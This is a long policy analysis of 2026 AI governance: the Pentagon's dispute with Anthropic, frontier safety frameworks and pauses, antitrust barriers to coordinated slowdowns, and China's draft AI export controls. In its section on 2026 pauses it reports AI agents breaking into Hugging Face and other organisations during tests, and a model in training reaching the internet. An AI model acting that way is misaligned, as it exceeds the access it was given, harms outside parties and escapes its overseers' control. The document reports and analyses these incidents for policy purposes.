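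The two courts' rulings on the statutes are compatible because Congress worded the statutes differently, but their rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Because officials had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years, the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded the company over a contract term rather than its opinions. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of the company. Michael's memo supports her finding, since he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's refusal probably explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, and the publicity helps explain why it went so much further than that.

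On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

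For now, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report. The ban may reach further in practice, because a contractor can't easily tell whether it covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and some may remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

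### Who should decide what the military does with a model?

The government argues that voters elect a president to command the armed forces, and Congress sets the limits. In its view, a company can decline to sell, but it shouldn't control the lawful uses of a system it has supplied and the military depends on. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that such control creates "operational uncertainty".

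Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Commanders would not want to call a supplier during an attack. But the Pentagon could have avoided this by buying another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The government replied that cancelling one contract would leave Claude inside other contractors' products. The D.C. Circuit accepted the government's wish for a "clean break", while Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors.

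Michael has also overstated the restrictions. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for weapons development. But RedState, which is sympathetic to the government, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed.

Anthropic had separate reasons for its two limits. For the limit on lethal autonomous weapons, it said its tests showed that Claude was not reliable enough to run them by itself, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. The Pentagon can answer that it tests the models too and knows more about weapons. That testing weakens Anthropic's claim to be the best judge of when Claude is ready, though it also undermines the Pentagon's fear of sabotage. Even so, a developer has seen more of its model's failures than any customer has, and a buyer would normally take the developer's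 warning seriously.

Amodei argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can buy location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. Until recently they lacked the staff to study everyone's records, but a model could combine those records into profiles of millions of people. A promise to obey the law gives little protection if the law allows this. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons, and the department can rewrite it.

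Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little, and Trump's November agreement with Xi on human involvement suggests the same. The government's better reply is that Congress should close gaps in the law, because nobody elected Amodei. Anthropic would have to answer that Congress hasn't done so and that the company's conditions cover only its own product.

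### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its contract allows "all lawful purposes", but the company says it kept limits on three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It planned to enforce these limits by running the models on its own cloud service, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff. But the wording on weapons applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo.

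xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful standard for classified systems a few days earlier. Google reportedly followed in April, in an agreement that discourages the same two uses without giving the company a veto. So two of the three rivals claim limits much like Anthropic's, but the Pentagon has more say over what those limits mean.

Civilian agencies may ask for similar terms. In March the General Services Administration, which negotiates many of their purchases, proposed a contract clause letting the government use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, a much narrower matter than who controls a model's use.

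Workers and trade groups were less accommodating than the companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did four technology trade associations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Contractors' associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment. A rival could gain Anthropic's business but still lose if the government later applied the same label to it.

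### Did the limit fail?

People often say that a limit set by one firm is pointless if its rivals will sell without that limit. Hegseth made much the same point to Amodei in February, when he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

His prediction about the customer was mostly right, though replacing Claude took longer than his deadline implied. The military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October and were already deploying other frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By 20 November Michael was saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". Despite Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon could still use AI for either purpose if it wanted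 to and another supplier's terms allowed it.

But the refusal had some effect on those terms. OpenAI might have promised less if Anthropic had not just made surveillance and autonomous weapons front-page news, though nobody can know. From April, several government agencies also worked with Anthropic on Mythos, which was hard to replace, despite the brief restriction on Mythos 5 in June. A supplier with a unique product can evidently refuse terms from one part of the government while another part asks for its help.

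The Pentagon's pressure also gave Anthropic little reason to change what it sells to everyone else. The company already made a separate version for national security customers, so it could have loosened the military's terms without changing the public's.

### What Anthropic lost, and what it didn't

Anthropic's clearest loss was military work, including its own agreement of up to $200 million and sales through contractors who build on Claude. Before Lin's injunction, it estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. The company still says it has lost billions, according to CNA's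 *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but no court has checked that figure.

Anthropic's commercial business nevertheless grew very fast. The company put its annualised revenue at about $14 billion in February, just before the break with the Pentagon, and above $30 billion in April. It listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The shares closed 17% above the offer price that day but lost much of that gain before trading opened the next morning.

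The growth doesn't show that the designation was harmless, since sales might have grown faster without it and Lin's injunction stopped the wider boycott after only a month. But the growth does suggest that Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon was one small customer among many. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

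## Safety commitments among competing AI firms

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate protections in place. Hegseth met Amodei about military uses of Claude the same day, but the timing was probably a coincidence. Anthropic's limits on military use threatened its government business, whereas the company thought that keeping the pledge might one day leave it behind the leading developers.

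### How a safety framework works

The pledge was part of Anthropic's September 2023 safety framework, the first of its kind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company tests each new model against capability thresholds. If a model crosses one, the company must add stronger protections before deciding to proceed. One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. The required protections include programs called classifiers, which screen users' questions and the model's answers, and security against theft of the model's weights. A higher threshold is the ability to give a well-funded team expertise that only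 a few hundred specialists in the world have.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. It must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing a model that reaches the High level. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards.

Testing is the weakest step. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

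Some capabilities are hard to define. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI doubles the rate of AI progress. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 9 times. Doubling the rate would mean making two years' progress in one, or an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic rewrote this definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI is doing much of the research but overall progress stays steady because other factors are slowing it down. That is defensible, since the company is trying to detect runaway acceleration, but Anthropic could automate much of its research without triggering the strictest protections.

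### What happens if rivals don't follow

All three leading developers' safety commitments allow exceptions if competitors are less careful. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks.

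The last condition makes OpenAI's clause better than it looks. If two developers each promised to stay more protective than the other, neither could use the clause to undercut the other. But if a rival had almost no safeguards, a developer could meet the condition with weak safeguards of its own.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser and did not list conditions like OpenAI's. The company recommended some protections to the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

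Anthropic's clause has changed the most. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In its second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The current policy starts from lower commitments and lists the situations in which Anthropic will do more:

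- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
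- If one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A "highly capable" model is one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, so the first two commitments may not apply for some time.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong protections and lower them if others were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others are careful or if it is well ahead. In the two-firm game, a firm matches its rival under both policies. The policies differ when a firm doesn't know what its rival is doing, which is most of the time. Anthropic used to need evidence before it could weaken its protections, but now it doesn't have to strengthen them until it has evidence,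 and it admits that it often won't have enough.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without protections that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop training or deploying such models if it lacked those protections.

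Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pledge was that one careful developer cannot make the world safe. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

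Anthropic also had practical reasons for dropping the pledge. It cites a study by the research organisation RAND, according to which the strongest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services, is "currently not possible". A company that must stop when it crosses a threshold also has an incentive to find that it hasn't crossed it. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

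Critics mostly objected to the loss of trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was, given its escape clause. They also worry that other developers will copy the retreat but not what Anthropic added in return, which was a public list of safety goals and a regular Risk Report. In the report, Anthropic must explain why it went ahead with its models, including some that it uses only internally.

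Williams and Freund nevertheless eventually accepted the revision. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would break when tested. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections. But Williams and Freund argue that if the company really believes only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation.

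The revision fits poorly with the prediction that developers keep burdensome promises while they are comfortably ahead. In October Amodei said that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and given up much of "a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic had an unusually good lead in the month it dropped its pledge. In the policy, Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up a promise that it expected to become too burdensome, before any rival had forced it to. Anthropic did still use its lead for caution, spending several months of it on a restricted release.

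### What the companies stopped in 2026

A few months after this retreat, the leading developers began to hold back. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The table lists the main things the two companies then stopped or withheld.

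| Developer | What it held back | How long | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The intrusion, and concern about Astra's cyber abilities |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments, and outside cyber tests | Several weeks in the summer | Apparently, the break-ins by its own models |
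| OpenAI | The full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra | Since its release in September | A Critical rating under OpenAI's framework |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, after an incident on 20 September | A model in training got onto the internet |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September | Internal tests of whether it stayed within its instructions |
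| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | Its own decision, with no incident |

(In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward. It usually comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge collection of text.)

OpenAI's August pauses came with lasting burdens. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI also restricted network access across its research systems and began work on another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

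Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's highest threshold. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It released the model two days later, on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities. This restriction depends heavily on how carefully OpenAI checks people, and Max Justicz got into its programme for defenders very easily.

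The September pause was the broadest and was also short, lasting 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It also said that it now requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough, and that this requirement will slow its releases.

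Most of these steps followed an incident or a bad test result. No regulator ordered any of them, and none was a response to a rival's restraint. This pattern fits the two-firm game, because the intrusion harmed an outsider but also harmed OpenAI, which had to pay for more monitoring and face a Senate inquiry.

Competitors kept releasing models, so OpenAI could not count on them to wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's 11-day pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. None of this shows that Anthropic or Google cut safeguards to take advantage of the pause, and they may have planned the releases long before.

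### A pause that outsiders can't see

Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in an essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as the second part of an essay from September. He said that Anthropic wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. The company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

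Anthropic has also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The rule is meant to give people time to study each model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic could check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the training start. Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough and which research counts as safety research. Meanwhile, it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. Anthropic has postponed the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but the delay has cost it little revenue so far.

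The criticism about verification is right, though there is some evidence that the delay is real. As Tech Trenches itself notes, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October. Companies can face legal liability for false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But competitors can't tell from this how much safer the next model will be, or whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway.

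*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' claims. It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, the best that current practice achieves, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out material deception. The paper recommends that the leading developers aim for the second level soon, because nobody yet knows how to do the third or fourth. A second-level audit could probably confirm that Anthropic changed its training schedule. It would also cover whole organisations and the models they use internally, including the kind of work under way when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

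### From matching pledges to requests for a law

In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in whether or not anyone else did. This was a firmer promise than its June pledge to slow down, which, according to Tech Trenches, applied only if every rival did the same. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

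Three days later Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can be careful without a pact, but it doesn't show that the least careful company will be.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Through the accord, Meta and xAI accepted outside auditing in principle, which Anthropic's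 Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman could not have achieved by themselves. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors can see and whether they publish anything. The government's framework for testing models before release, finished in August, is still secret, which is not a good precedent.

By 30 November both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for binding rules. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. His aim is to slow recursive self-improvement. He doesn't think current AI can achieve this without people, but he says it may be possible soon. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was already "seeing all these early signs" of recursive self-improvement.

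On the same day, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. As РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, so that careful companies would not suffer commercially. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It concedes that perplexity doesn't show whether people can control the model, and wants developers to prove first that they can monitor its behaviour.

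The two companies want different limits, but both have the same problem with voluntary ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also thinks that rules written for companies with large legal teams will protect those companies from new competitors. The June restriction on Anthropic's models lends some support to his first point. The second depends on the details of the rules, since a waiting period that applies only to the most capable models would not affect most start-ups.

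In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi raises a different objection. Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to adopt them. Amodei gives an example from hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. thezvi accepts that this can work, but points out that Anthropic has to stay near the front to do it, which also pushes its rivals to build powerful AI faster, and this is a poor trade if Anthropic's best practices are still inadequate.

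### What the law already requires

Some of these voluntary promises have already become law. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra safety duties for the most powerful models. The Code of Practice gives developers a recognised way to comply, and includes a chapter on assessing and reducing severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

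California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. These laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but the company still largely decides what to commit to. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so its more ambitious goals are in a different document that regulators may not be able to enforce.

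This looks like the start of a shared standard on disclosure, and frontier developers were already doing much of what the laws now require. But in July 2026 the EU, under pressure over competitiveness, amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Supporters said companies needed more time and the technical standards were not ready. The delay leaves the duties for frontier models in place, but it came before the high-risk rules could raise standards elsewhere, and it counts against the idea that rules in a large, rich market only get stricter.

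### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

OpenAI and Anthropic could not sign a contract to delay their next models without legal risk, even if their chief executives trusted each other completely. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and courts usually condemn such agreements without considering their benefits. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding by engineers protected the public from unsafe work. Agreeing to slow down a technology can also be the offence, as in the government's case accusing American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, which they settled in 1969.

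The companies still have several lawful options. Each can pause on its own or copy a policy that a rival has announced, as long as the companies haven't agreed on it. They can lobby Congress together. Courts are usually more lenient about joint technical standards, such as a common test for dangerous capabilities, because they weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims.

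A joint commitment to admit evaluators is legally much safer for AI companies than a joint six-week pause. Antitrust law allows the companies to check on each other more easily than it allows them to slow down together, although they need to do both to escape the prisoner's dilemma. This also gives them a good reason to ask legislators to require a waiting period, since they could all observe it without conspiring.

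*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the government state when AI companies may coordinate and share information on safety. That would help, but official guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can sue under antitrust law for three times their losses.

### Which customers pay for safety

CNAS also considers whether customer demand would make developers careful without any agreement. It expects businesses and governments to demand more safety and security than consumers do, because these buyers are more averse to risk. Consumers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, and much of the harm from misuse falls on other people. A developer that sells mainly to banks and hospitals should therefore have more commercial reason to invest in security than one that sells a chatbot to the public.

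In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted a reliable model but also wanted Anthropic's restrictions removed. A cautious customer asks for protection against its own losses, which may not protect the people it uses the product on.

Models that developers use themselves pose the greatest difficulty. CNAS warns that internal use is hard for governments to see and can hide both misuse and misbehaviour by the models. No outside customer can complain or switch to a competitor. The summer's break-ins happened during companies' own evaluations, and the September incident happened during training. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, so internal use is growing. CNAS recommends requiring developers to tell the government about serious risks from their internal models. It also recommends that Congress settle in advance who is liable for harm, including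 harm from models that a developer never sells.

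## China's open models and its draft AI export rules

A developer that sells access to its model can tighten the safeguards later or cut off a customer who misuses it. Most leading Chinese developers have given up that control by publishing their models' weights. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed requiring licenses for some of these companies' exports, and foreign users began to ask whether they could still download the next models.

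### Why give a model away?

Chinese developers started behind their American competitors, and many foreign customers didn't trust them. ChinaTalk (2026) argues that publishing weights won these companies trust and users around the world, at the expense of revenue. A European bank that won't send its documents to a server in China, for example, can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. Publishing weights also helps a company that is short of chips, because foreign cloud providers can run the model on their own chips.

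Openness also helps with hiring. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that publishing made the company attractive to engineers, and that it was more a cultural choice than a commercial one.

Publishing a model also puts pressure on rivals' prices. Any cloud company can host it, and the hosts undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running the model. After DeepSeek released a cheap open model in May 2024, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance cut their prices within weeks, with Alibaba cutting its prices by up to 97%.

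The same competition limits what the developer can charge. In its licence for Kimi K2, Moonshot asked the largest commercial users only to display the model's name. The strategy therefore suits Alibaba, which also sells cloud computing, better than a start-up that depends on its models for revenue.

The developer can't recall the model either. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

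### How far behind are open models?

In October 2025 the research group Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, based on an index that combines many benchmarks. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The second figure is larger partly because Chinese developers started well behind, while Meta, an American company, published many of the best early open models.

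In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The gap for cyber operations may differ from these general figures. An index averages scores across subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, for which developers can prepare using public tests. In a cyber operation, an agent has to complete a long chain of steps, so small differences in reliability compound. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes a 20-step attack 36% of the time, compared with 12% for a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time.

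The estimated lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their best cyber abilities from most customers, so open models may be closer to what the public can use than to what the companies have. All these estimates predate the summer of 2026, when Chinese start-ups made significant progress in closing the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A shorter lag means defenders gain less time when an American company withholds a dangerous model.

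### The dispute over distillation

American developers say that Chinese companies have kept up partly through distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms of service forbid it.

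OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence against DeepSeek, and Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax and only about 150,000 by DeepSeek. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the total would be 16 billion tokens, compared with the tens of trillions that developers use in pretraining. That is too little to build a frontier model on its own, but it might be enough to improve a good model's coding or tool use, which Anthropic said were among the targets.

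DeepSeek answered the earlier charge when it published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but the web pages in its training data included some text written by OpenAI's models. The three companies did not immediately respond to Anthropic's accusation, and Beijing has called similar claims by the US government baseless. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's accusation because the evidence is in its account logs and the Chinese companies' training data. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation, which may still be true.

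### Safety rules at home

China regulated AI at home long before it proposed to restrict exports of the most capable models. It introduced security assessments in 2023, and since September 2025 it has required online services to label AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* also describes guidance from a national standards committee that sorts incidents at AI services into four grades. Under the guidance, a provider should report a serious incident immediately if, for example, it affects more than 10,000 users. Serious incidents include large data leaks and grave violations of "core socialist values".

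China has mostly penalized forbidden content and failure to register. Draft ethics rules from August 2025 came closer to addressing Western safety researchers' concerns, since they would require a second review by experts for some research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems. In early November 2026, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers, according to Ding and Anderson.

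### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies. The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted technologies, which require an export licence. The government has kept the catalogue since 2001 and revised it in July 2025, when it added a battery technology, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*.

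Twelve of the proposed additions concern solar power, five biomedicine and 23 AI. The Beijing law firm behind Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes them in detail:

| Area | Prohibited | Licence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service; core technology of the largest or most capable models |
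| Agents | High-performance agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure | Agents above set thresholds for planning, using tools or working together |
| Cyber | AI that writes and disguises malicious code able to attack such systems | AI-assisted search for vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
| Chips and clusters | | Some designs for AI and memory chips; technology for running more than 10,000 AI chips together |
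| Media and language | Some systems for verifying whether media is fake | Other deepfake detectors; voiceprint recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |

Chinese law calls data "important" if a leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. "Core" data is more sensitive. A model trained on important data is exempt from that entry if the data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions.

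The entry on core technology matters most to the leading developers. It covers the weights, source code, architecture and training methods of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations. The largest took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth as many. But four Chinese models have more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion. Many Chinese models use only a small part of the network for each token, which saves computing power. A common estimate of training operations is 6 × the parameters in use × the number of training tokens. The Qwen model's name indicates that it uses 95 billion parameters at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens, which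 is an assumption, the formula gives:

6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

If the model used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token, the result would be about 5 × 10²⁶, well over the threshold. The parameter test therefore covers models that the computing-power test misses, although a developer could avoid it by keeping a model to 1.9 trillion parameters.

The top-ten test is vaguer. Rankings can be based on overall performance, safety, training efficiency or even usage, so a fairly weak but popular model could need a licence. The draft also doesn't specify a ranking body.

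### Is publishing weights an export?

MOFCOM answered part of this question in an official question-and-answer statement, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces. It said that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. For a restricted model, this gives:

| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Through a website, app or programming interface (API) | Not an export of the model |
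| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export of the model |
| On foreign servers that the Chinese company owns | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| By first publication of the weights | Automatic licence proposed |
| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Requiring even an automatic licence for first publication implies that first publication is an export. MOFCOM promises that companies can go ahead almost as soon as they file, but it hasn't released all the details and could later make "automatic" approval slower or conditional. The exemption for public technology, oddly, also covers the prohibited AI entries. A company might break the law by publishing a prohibited model, but the controls would no longer apply to the model afterwards.

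One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue is in force, companies must register before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. Registration covers sales of a technology to foreigners, licences for its use abroad and changes that put it under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no precedent for the requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing.

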